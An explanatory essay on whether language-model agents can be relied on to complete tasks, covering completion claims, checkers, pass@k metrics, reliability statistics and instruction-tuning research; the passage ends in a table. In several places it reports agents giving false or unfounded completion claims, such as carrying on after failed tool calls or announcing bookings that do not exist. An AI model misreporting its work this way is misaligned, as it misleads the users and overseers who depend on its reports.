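# Whether language models can be trusted to complete any task a user sets, and what confidence in completion requires

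## What it means for a model to complete a task

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. People use these models to answer questions and draft letters, and increasingly give them whole tasks, along with access to files and accounts. A model completes a task when the result is what the user asked for. Whether it has done so depends on the actual ledger, file or booking, and the model can wrongly report that it has finished. How far a user can rely on a model therefore depends on how often its reports match the results, and on what anyone can do to check.

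### From predicted text to an agent

Developers make a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a large body of text through the model, which repeatedly assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) so that the actual next piece would receive a higher probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Given the line "Reconcile these invoices", a base model may simply add a likely next line, as if continuing a memo.

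Post-training gives a base model the habit of answering requests. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of requests with good replies, sometimes surprisingly few of them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies and the training procedure rewards the desirable ones. The reward may be based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on a program that checks the answer. Both methods make some kinds of output more probable, but neither ensures that the model will complete a task that a user sets in the future.

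A model on its own only produces text. It reads files, calls tools and takes actions through software called a harness. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. When the model writes a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps in this way. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing "an agent" means testing the harness and the model together.

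In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models on month-end bookkeeping. Their plain harness offered 91 tools, including ones for spreadsheets, PDFs, mail and accounting software, and allowed up to 500 steps per task. In a second harness, which they built with the finance-software company Ramp, a run ends when the model stops calling tools. The end of such a run doesn't show that the task is complete, because nothing in the loop compares the books with the request.

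### Four things that "done" can mean

In an invented example, the finance manager of a small wholesaler gives an agent September's 140 supplier invoices and the bank statement, and asks it to reconcile the two. Benchek and colleagues define reconciling as tying two sources together, identifying the differences and explaining or correcting them. Twenty minutes later the agent replies that it is done, that 137 invoices match a payment, and that a spreadsheet lists the three that do not. This reply is a completion claim, which is an agent's statement that all or part of a task is done.

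The claim may be both correct and checked. The three discrepancies are the only ones, and a bookkeeper who went through the invoices and payments found the same three. The manager can close the month and explain why she trusts the figures.

The model's work may also be correct but unchecked. The spreadsheet is the same and the books are in equally good order, but because nobody has checked, the manager isn't in a position to know that the answer is right.

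The result may also be wrong but plausible. For example, the agent may match a €4,200 bill to a €4,200 payment that settled a different bill from the same supplier, so that an unpaid invoice is marked as paid. The amounts agree and the spreadsheet looks tidy. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found many errors of this kind when six models had to produce accounts from synthetic bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts. In one part of the tests, 52% of the bookkeeping entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents, and stronger instructions about citation lowered that figure by only 1.4 percentage points. The manager can't tell this case from one where the result is correct but unchecked, because the agent sends the same message in both.

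The last possibility is a result that meets the request as worded but misses an unstated requirement. Suppose a supplier billed one delivery twice, under two invoice numbers, and the wholesaler paid both. The agent reports two matches because each invoice has a payment. That is all the user literally asked for, but any bookkeeper would also have flagged the duplicate bill.

Whether the agent failed here depends on the task specification, meaning what the user asked for, including conditions the user did not state but plainly expected. Real requests depend heavily on such unstated conditions. Benchek and colleagues wrote their prompts to resemble an accountant's ordinary instructions, so they left out methods that a competent accountant would already know. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) contains a harder variant, in which models must build a tool that flags supplier invoices for human review, but the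 request never gives the rule for flagging. The model has to learn the rule by asking the person who wants the tool.

However, the specification does not include everything a user or an examiner had in mind. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, that found a request for a script that did not specify where to save it, although the tests required one particular location. An agent that saved the script elsewhere would have failed the tests despite doing what the user asked. Anthropic considers a task well made if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on a result, and this seems a fair standard for unstated conditions too. By that standard, the specification covers the double billing but not the undisclosed file location.

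Sometimes the specification calls for no finished product. In 230 of the 710 test records that Tumpati and colleagues used, the documents contradicted one another, and the right response was to name the contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty.

### Who or what decides

A checker is any procedure that decides whether the agent completed the task. A program test usually takes the fewest resources. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has agents handle simulated customers of a shop and an airline, then compares the database with the one final state that the customer's wishes and the company's rules allow. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) attaches several checks to each of 507 business tasks, scores each check 0 or 1, and multiplies the scores, so a single missing or unwanted change makes the total 0. Developers often prefer partial credit, and Anthropic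 recommends it to them, because an agent that identifies the customer but gets the refund wrong is better than one that fails immediately. Multiplication better reflects the outcome for the customer, who has no refund in either case.

Program tests are quick and repeatable, but they check only what someone thought to specify. Yao and colleagues concede that passing their test may be necessary but not sufficient for success: an agent could return an order without the explicit customer confirmation that the shop's policy requires, and still pass. A program that adds up September's invoices and payments would also miss the double billing.

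When a result can take many acceptable forms, evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that checks the work, usually against a rubric (a list of pass-or-fail criteria for the task). Benchek and colleagues compared their judge with the majority verdict of three human experts on 1,687 criteria, and it agreed on 97.1% of them. Of the 867 criteria that the experts found unmet, the judge passed 28, or about 3%. This false acceptance rate matters more than the agreement rate to somebody who intends to rely on the work. It was also measured under favourable conditions, since accountants had written an average of nearly 14 criteria per task, whereas the finance manager has no such list for September.

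Judges and tests are still calibrated against human reviewers, but reviewers are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree. The three experts all agreed on 89.2% of the criteria. The strictest checker is a formal proof, an argument written so that a small program can verify every step. A proof covers every case included in its statement, which helps with a theorem or a sorting routine, but nobody has formally stated what it means for September to be in order.

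### At all, every time, and how anyone would know

People who ask whether a model "can" reconcile invoices may be asking whether it can do the task at all, whether it does the task every time, or whether anyone can tell that it did. These questions can have different answers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average success rate only partly answers them, because it doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails on certain known tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent.

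Researchers score repeated attempts in three ways. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the share of tasks on which all k succeed. Suppose the wholesaler's agent tries three jobs four times each:

| Job | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | At least one success | All four succeed |
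|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match invoices to payments | pass | pass | pass | pass | yes | yes |
| Find deliveries billed twice | pass | fail | pass | pass | yes | no |
| Explain each discrepancy | fail | fail | pass | fail | yes | no |

Eight of the twelve attempts succeed, so pass@1 is 67%. The agent completes every task at least once in four attempts, so pass@4 is 100%, but it completes only one of the three tasks all four times, so pass^4 is 33%. The same results can therefore support both the claim that the agent can do everything on the list and the claim that it does only a third of it dependably.

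For a smaller k, evaluators average over every possible choice of k attempts from those they ran. If a task had c successes in n attempts, its contributions are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^{k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The search for double billing succeeded in three of four attempts. All six possible pairs of attempts include at least one success, so the job contributes 1 to pass@2. Only three of the pairs contain no failure, so it contributes one half to pass^2. Averaged over the three jobs, pass@2 is 83% and pass^2 is 50%.

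According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the formulas hold when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Benchmarks meet this condition by restoring the database before each attempt. Office work can easily violate it. In a live ledger, for example, a second attempt starts with whatever changes the first one made. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also warns that an agent's success in every observed run does not prove that its true probability of success is one.

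The measures differ widely on real systems. In accounting tests that Benchek and colleagues published in July 2026, the best pass@8 was 21.5% and the best pass^8 was 2.6%. Li and colleagues ran each of their business tasks 20 times. The small open model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks and every time on 11%. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in the comparison, had a pass@1 of 66.5% and a pass^20 of 47.5%.

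A high pass@k helps a user only if they can identify the attempt that succeeded. Programmers often can, by running the tests on each candidate and keeping the one that passes. The finance manager with eight different spreadsheets has eight completion claims and no way to choose among them. Whether anyone can tell that the task was completed is therefore a separate question from the other two. Every figure in the last few paragraphs comes from evaluators who had an answer key, and a user who already had the answers would seldom need the agent.

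Even when a task has an answer key, an agent's behavior is a poor guide to whether it completed the task. Li and colleagues report that many failed attempts ended cleanly, after valid changes to the records. Most failures began with a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover, and sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked. Anthropic similarly distinguishes what an agent says from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may say "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

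### Why "any task" is harder than one task

A company that sells only an invoice reconciler can test it on invoices. It can collect awkward cases from its customers, write a check for each, and rerun the checks whenever the model changes. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures a great start, and expects that, before release, a new version will pass nearly all of the tasks the product could already handle. The company also knows who will look at the output. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish tools that assist a person from tools that act unattended. They allow assisting tools a "discount" on reliability because someone reviews their output.

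A general assistant receives requests that nobody listed in advance. A manager may ask it to reconcile invoices, draft a lease and find out why the warehouse scanner has stopped working, all on the same day. Most such requests have no test, and success on tested tasks carries over only partly to the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because they excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks, and it describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in practice.

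A model's completion rate can vary widely even among similar office jobs. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 68.6% of attempts at retail tasks but only 8.3% at car-insurance tasks, in the same sandbox and under the same scoring rules. The newer Claude Opus 5 completed 80.7% and 65.8%, but only 50% on hotel and travel bookings, so its retail results alone would have led someone to overestimate its performance there. The researchers had also removed ambiguous goals and results that no program could verify, whereas an arbitrary request may have either.

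Nobody can test a model on every request beforehand, so confidence in completion has to rest on indirect evidence. Statistical theory gives the number of successes needed to support a given claim of reliability, if future tasks resemble the tested ones. Researchers use training experiments to study why a model follows instructions it never saw in training, and they reword instructions in controlled ways to test whether the model still follows them. Repeated runs measure consistency on tasks with an answer key. Researchers also compare agents' reports of completion with logs of what the agents did. Most of the other measurements depend on tests, judges and reviewers, so researchers audit these to estimate their errors. Observation of real use covers the tasks people actually delegate, but most of these tasks have no answer key for checking whether they were completed.

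## How much evidence a claim of reliability needs

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has reconciled twenty months of invoices, and a bookkeeper who checked each month found no mistakes. An agent that never fails would produce this record, but an agent that succeeds in 90% of months would also produce it about once in eight tries. A run of successes is evidence against a given success rate only if an agent with that rate would rarely produce such a run. A tester can use this to calculate how long the run has to be.

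### Trials without a failure

Assume that every job succeeds with the same probability r and that no job affects another. The chance of n successes in a row is then r multiplied by itself n times. To claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least r, a tester needs a run so long that an agent at r would complete it no more than 5% of the time:

$$r^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(r)}.$$

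Dividing by ln(r) reverses the inequality because ln(r) is negative. For a success rate of 99%, −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the tester needs 299 clean trials. A rate of 99.9% requires 2,995, and each further nine in the success rate multiplies the number of trials by about ten. As a rule of thumb, n clean trials support a failure rate below roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. The agent's twenty good months support a success rate of at least 86%.

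The 95% confidence level describes the test method. An agent whose true success rate is below 99% has less than a 5% chance of passing all 299 trials, but this does not mean that an agent which passed has a 95% chance of being above 99%. That probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe about the agent before the test.

A single failure noticeably increases the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing controllers that learned by trial and error, gives the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence: 45 if none fails, 77 if one does, 105 if two do and 132 if three do. These figures hold only if the tester fixes the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the record looks good enough will sometimes stop at a lucky moment. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) avoids this problem with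 confidence bounds that hold whenever the tester stops, though they increase the number of runs by a small multiple.

Often there isn't enough evidence yet to say whether an agent is reliable. For this reason, *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, includes "inconclusive" among its three possible verdicts. In its worked example, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 trials because the confidence interval reaches down to 78.9%, below the 85% threshold the agent has to meet.

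Language models can produce much longer records without a failure when a program checks their output. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) had models translate ordinary English into SysML v2, a formal language for describing engineered systems, and revise their output until it conformed to the language's rules. All 604 combinations of prompt and model eventually conformed, which supports a success rate of at least 99.51% with 95% confidence. The researchers limit that claim to prompts of the same kind and to the mixture of four models they used. Conformance is also narrower than completing the user's task, since a description can follow every rule of the language and still describe the wrong system.

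Tests can be far longer when runs cost little and marking is automatic. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated failure rates on variants of individual school mathematics problems, with an evaluation size of one million. On one problem template, the small open model gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct failed 0.0614% of the time. A test of a few hundred questions would almost certainly have missed this difference. Even when a model had no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate was 0.00053%.

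The formula also depends on what counts as a trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results published by AI developers. OpenAI counted repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks attempted 30 times each, and Google counted challenges attempted between 5 and 30 times, treating a challenge as a success if any attempt succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly in the formula as independent trials. A "0%" reported without a denominator or a rounding rule is weaker evidence still, because it may not mean that no event occurred.

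### The levels that aviation and industry require

Engineers who build safety equipment have worked with such numbers for decades. The industrial standard IEC 61508 has four safety levels for equipment that must act on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system. Each level limits the probability that the equipment will fail dangerously when it is needed.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Safety level with this upper limit |
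|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4 |

Aviation sets much stricter limits. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, lowers the permitted frequency of a failure as its consequences get worse. A major failure, such as one that significantly increases the crew's workload, may occur at most on the order of once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic failure on the order of once in a billion. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the limit for catastrophic failures from an objective of less than one accident in ten million hours, divided among about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal crash.

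Testing alone cannot establish very high levels of reliability. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

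Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, the probability that a system will run for a further t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer can claim more only by starting with a strong belief that the system is reliable. In one example, an observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must essentially believe from the start that the system will last a million.

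Physics can support such a belief about a bridge, because engineers know which loads weaken the structure and can build it to carry several times the expected load. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software mostly lacks this gradual relation between stress and failure, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under heavy stress. A good record with earlier products helps only modestly. If a developer's previous eight releases all met the target, an observer with no other knowledge should give the ninth a (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, probability of meeting it. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so only a long run without failure after the repair gives confidence in the repaired software. The same reasoning applies when a provider replaces the model behind an agent.

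In aviation, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible. Instead of relying on the count, it has manufacturers check requirements, design and implementation throughout development, and it forbids designs in which a single failure is catastrophic. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at level 4 but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Language models are hard to fit into the FAA's approach because their behavior comes from training, and an inspector has no written design to compare with the requirements.

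Proving that a program works on most inputs can reduce the testing it needs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling takes about three billion runs without a failure. But if a proof covers all inputs except a region that comes up once in a thousand runs, the tester only has to show that the failure rate inside that region is below one in a million. By the same calculation, that takes about three million failure-free runs on inputs from the region. This works for ordinary programs, provided that the tester knows how often each kind of input occurs.

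Few office tasks need these extreme levels. Rabanser and colleagues borrow from safety-critical engineering the principle that failures differ in severity. They leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare disaster. A wholesaler could reasonably accept one misfiled receipt in a hundred but set a far stricter limit on payments to the wrong account. Butler and Finelli also note that testing becomes feasible when a system handles few inputs and testers can run it much faster than in normal use. For an agent, checking the results is likely to be the slow part. If a bookkeeper needs half an hour to check each reconciliation, checking 2,995 of them takes about 1,500 hours.

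### Many steps and repeated attempts

An agent may have to get dozens of steps right in one task. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a chain of m steps succeeds with probability p to the power m. Seventy steps at 99% each give

$$0.99^{70} \approx 0.495,$$

so the agent finishes about half its tasks. To finish 99% of them it could afford only one error in roughly 7,000 steps.

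This simple product is often a poor forecast. With seventy steps, a per-step success rate of 99% is compatible with any overall success rate from 30% to 99%. The overall rate is 30% if the seventy possible errors never occur in the same run, since each then ruins a different 1% of runs. It is 99% if they always occur together, for example because one unreadable file causes them all. Steps in a real run depend on one another because the harness gives the model the text of everything that came before, so an early misreading can mislead it later.

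An agent can also repair its mistakes. If it notices and corrects four out of five, the effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of finishing seventy steps rises from about 50% to 87%. The size of this effect helps explain why most failures in Li and colleagues' business tasks began with an error from which the agent did not recover. But an agent can't undo some steps, such as a payment that has already left the account.

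The difference between agents that fail at random and agents that always fail on the same tasks matters again when agents attempt each task more than once. In the table, one agent has a 60% chance of success on each task, and the other always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance on every task | 60% | 21.6% | 93.6% |
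| Always succeeds on 60% of tasks, never on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

For the first agent, pass^3 is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6. The second repeats its earlier result each time, so further attempts change nothing. Real agents lie somewhere between the two, and a single attempt per task cannot locate them. Two attempts can, because

$$\text{pass}^2 - (\text{pass@}1)^2$$

equals the variance of the success rate from task to task. It is 0 for the first agent and 0.24 for the second. The consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues uses the same information. For each task they take the success rate p, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks, which gives 0.04 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

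The difference between the two agents also changes the number of trials that a tester needs. Suppose an agent completes 30 tasks ten times each without a failure. If it has the same chance of success on every task, that makes 300 trials and supports a success rate of 99%. If it always repeats its result on a task, the last nine attempts at each task add no evidence, so the tester has only 30 trials, which support a claim that the agent can do about 90% of such tasks. Statistical methods sometimes ignore this difference. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents give consistent answers, and assumes that every task in a benchmark has the same expected consistency. This assumption makes the mathematics tractable, but it may well be false when a benchmark includes both easy and hard tasks.

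### Which tasks the numbers cover

All of these calculations assume that future tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Suppose an agent completes 99% of invoice jobs and 60% of lease jobs. It would score about 97% on a test made up of 95% invoice jobs and 5% lease jobs. For a user whose work is split evenly between the two, it would succeed 79.5% of the time, even though the test was run correctly.

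Reliability therefore depends on both the agent and the stream of tasks it receives. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure, where the tasks are drawn from an "operational profile" that gives the probability of each kind of task. Littlewood and Strigini had made the same point about ordinary software, where an operating system can be reliable at one site and troublesome at another. They knew of no method for using a reliability figure from one site to calculate the figure for another.

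Scores can differ widely even between tests of the same kind of work. Raj and colleagues report that leading models solved about 77% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from public software projects, as of February 2026, but 36% in a variant that its maintainers keep updating with new problems. They take this as evidence that models may have seen the older problems in training. But the two sets contain different problems, so earlier exposure may not explain the whole gap.

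A promise to complete *any* task would have to cover every possible stream of requests. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, shows why no learning method can deliver this. Suppose requests differ in three yes-or-no features, which makes eight kinds, and each kind has one correct action, A or B. There are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules for choosing the action. A learner has seen the correct action for six of the eight kinds. Four rules still fit everything it saw, and for each unseen kind two of them require A and two require B, so either choice is right half the time on average over those rules. No learning method can raise this average, because for every rule on which a method does better than a coin toss, there is another on which it does worse by the same amount. The average falls as the number of possible actions grows, and it would be close to zero for a task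 that requires a whole document.

The usual reply is that the theorem gives every rule equal weight, although the rules are not equally likely in practice. Most of these rules are arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern. People set tasks for a purpose, describe them in ordinary language and want results that resemble earlier results, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing is already biased toward the patterns such tasks follow. This reply seems right to me, though incomplete, and the broad usefulness of language models is good evidence for it.

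Whether a language model completes a task depends on how well its predictions fit that task, and only measurement can establish this. If a request is unlike anything in the training data or the tests, neither gives grounds for promising the user that the model will complete it.

### What a checker adds

A checker can raise confidence in a particular result, even when the agent's general success rate is mediocre. By how much follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that work is right once a checker has passed it:

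$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{P(\text{right}) \times P(\text{passed} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{passed})}.$$

Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs and gets 700 right. A checker passes 95% of the right results and 20% of the wrong ones, so its false acceptance rate is 20%. It passes 665 right results and 60 wrong ones. Of these 725 results, about 92% are right, up from 70% before checking, but the checker also rejects 35 right results.

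A pass from the same checker is weaker evidence on harder work. If only 300 of the 1,000 jobs are right, the checker passes 285 right results and 140 wrong ones, so a result that passes has a 67% chance of being right. To judge how far to trust a pass, a user therefore needs to know how often the work is right as well as the checker's error rates. To reach 99% in the original example, where 70% of the work is right, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 20% to about 2.2%.

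A second checker helps only if its errors differ from the first checker's. If it has the same error rates but makes its errors independently, about 632 right jobs and 12 wrong ones pass both checks, and the share of passed jobs that are right rises to 98%. If it makes exactly the same errors as the first, it passes the same 725 jobs, and the share stays at 92%.

Independence is hard to obtain, as engineers learned when they had separate teams write the same program and combined the outputs by vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others, and an input on which one version fails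 is more likely to be one on which another fails.

Checkers can share errors for the same reason. Suppose half of the wrong results are so obvious that neither checker ever passes them, while each passes 40% of the subtle ones. Each checker still passes 20% of all wrong results. But 8% of wrong results now pass both checks, instead of the 4% that would pass if the checkers' errors were independent, and the share of accepted work that is right is 96% rather than 98%. Two model judges trained on similar text may share more errors than this.

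Testing can't easily show whether two checkers fail independently when their errors are rare. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, so they would fail together about once in ten billion hours if they were independent. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will most likely show no joint failure, and the tester will wrongly conclude that they are independent.

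Some methods use the model's own repeated answers as a check. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) has a model write several programs for one request, groups those that behave alike, and accepts an answer only if its group is large enough. If the model gives a particular answer half the time, at least eight of ten samples will agree on it 5.5% of the time. With twenty samples and the same 80% threshold, that drops to 0.6%. More samples therefore protect well against answers the model gives only some of the time, but not against mistakes it makes consistently. A wrong answer that comes up 90% of the time passes the eight-of-ten test in 93% of cases.

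### Accepting only some of the work

A user who can't make an agent reliable on everything may still be able to rely on part of its work. In selective prediction, a system gives each result a score, accepts those above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of results that it accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted results that are wrong. An invented record of 1,000 jobs shows how one trades against the other:

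| Lowest score accepted | Jobs accepted | Wrong jobs among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 300 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 700 | 105 | 70% | 15% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 20 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 150 | 3 | 15% | 2% |

An agent's confidence scores can help a user choose among jobs only if they have discrimination, meaning that they separate successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination as the share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher score. Calibration isn't enough, because an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every job is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help the user choose among them.

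Strict thresholds also leave few jobs from which to estimate the error rate. Three errors in 150 jobs is an observed rate of 2%, but the true rate could be as high as about 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the best results makes the observed rate even less reliable.

Conformal risk control is a way of choosing the threshold so that a stated bound holds. The user sets a limit α and collects n past jobs whose results somebody has marked right or wrong. For each threshold λ, let L be 1 if the system would have accepted a job that was wrong, and 0 otherwise. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

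$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \cdots + L_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra 1 allows for the worst case on the next job. With 999 past jobs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong ones. The probability that the next job is both accepted and wrong is then no more than 5%, regardless of how the model works or how poor its scores are, though poor scores force the system to accept fewer jobs.

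This 5% limit covers all jobs, including those the system refuses. If the system accepts 400 of 1,000 jobs and gets 50 of those 400 wrong, it meets the limit, but one in eight accepted jobs is wrong. A manager who sees only the accepted work cares about the one-in-eight rate.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the past jobs and the next one would not change their joint probability. The next job is then equally likely to be in any position among the n + 1, so the past error count is a fair guide to it. This condition can fail if the supplier or model version changes, the user starts to delegate harder jobs, or the agent's earlier actions alter files it works on later.

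Researchers have begun to apply these methods to agents. *CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control for an agent that operates a phone's screen. The user sets a budget for autonomy, and the method limits the rate of harmful actions among those the agent carries out. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies risk control to tool calls separately for each role, since an acceptable average can hide a high error rate in one group.

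*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses the case where exchangeability fails because an organisation keeps training its model while using it. The method tracks the evidence for each candidate threshold as results arrive, and lets the model act only at thresholds with enough evidence. The bound on the error rate among the actions taken holds at every point in time. It equals the chosen limit plus a term that halves each time the number of actions quadruples, so it is loose at first. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the risk falls steadily as the score rises.

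All these methods rely on marked results, so their bounds can be no more reliable than the marks. If the checker from the earlier example marks the past jobs, 60 of the 300 wrong ones are counted as right. To bound the real error rate, the finance manager would need a bookkeeper to mark all 999 jobs correctly.

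## How a few training examples yield a model that follows instructions in general

Developers can't show a model every request it will receive. The examples used to train the wholesaler's agent contained no September invoices from this company, and perhaps nothing about reconciling accounts. Yet when the finance manager writes to it, the agent treats her message as a task and starts comparing the two records. A general assistant is possible only because training on a small set of examples affects behavior on requests far outside that set. But nobody can tell from the examples alone what the model will do with a new request.

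Researchers first studied this transfer by training a model on some kinds of task and testing it on others. Around 2021, the teams behind FLAN, a Google model, and T0, an open one, did this with existing language tasks rewritten as instructions with answers. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) contrasts this design with that of later models such as InstructGPT and Alpaca, whose developers trained on varied requests with no clear boundary between tasks. The gains led people to believe that the models had learned to follow instructions. Some of the training sets held millions of examples, but it was unclear how many the models needed.

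### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a base model, Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa, on 1,000 requests with good replies, without reinforcement learning. The researchers collected 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The requests varied widely, but the replies all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

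They then gave the resulting model, LIMA, 300 new prompts, 230 of their own and 70 from Reddit. For each prompt, crowd workers compared LIMA's reply with another system's and chose the better one, or neither. The workers rated LIMA's reply as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, using the April 2023 version of each. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. One weakness is that the people who wrote the training prompts had been in close contact with those who wrote the test prompts, so the test prompts may have resembled the training prompts more than strangers' requests would.

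A reader can prefer a reply that doesn't do what the prompt requested, so Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 replies against the prompts' requirements. Forty-four met them, including 25 rated excellent. They also graded replies to 20 prompts that had no related example in the training set, and 16 of those replies met the requirements. One of the 20 prompts was a request to order a large pizza from Domino's. The model gave a link and instructions for ordering, and added that it could not place the order itself.

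The training set contained only single exchanges, so the researchers also tried the model in ten live conversations. It gave coherent replies but failed in 15 of 42 turns. They then retrained the base model with 30 dialogues added to the thousand examples, and the new version failed in 1 of 46 turns. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model how conversation works, so it had probably learned most of this during pretraining.

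Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is true, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training. In tests on a smaller LLaMa model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the replies, but filtering the examples for quality did. The researchers had ChatGPT grade the replies for helpfulness on a six-point scale, so the result concerns how helpful the replies seemed to ChatGPT.

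### Replies without requests

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned two small base models on LIMA's replies alone, with each request left blank. One of them, OLMo-7B, was a useful control because its developers had not intentionally put instruction examples into its pretraining data. A model judge compared each resulting model with the same base model trained on full pairs of requests and replies. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

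| Change to the base model | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Training on replies alone | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Training on school maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Training on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Training on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Training on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

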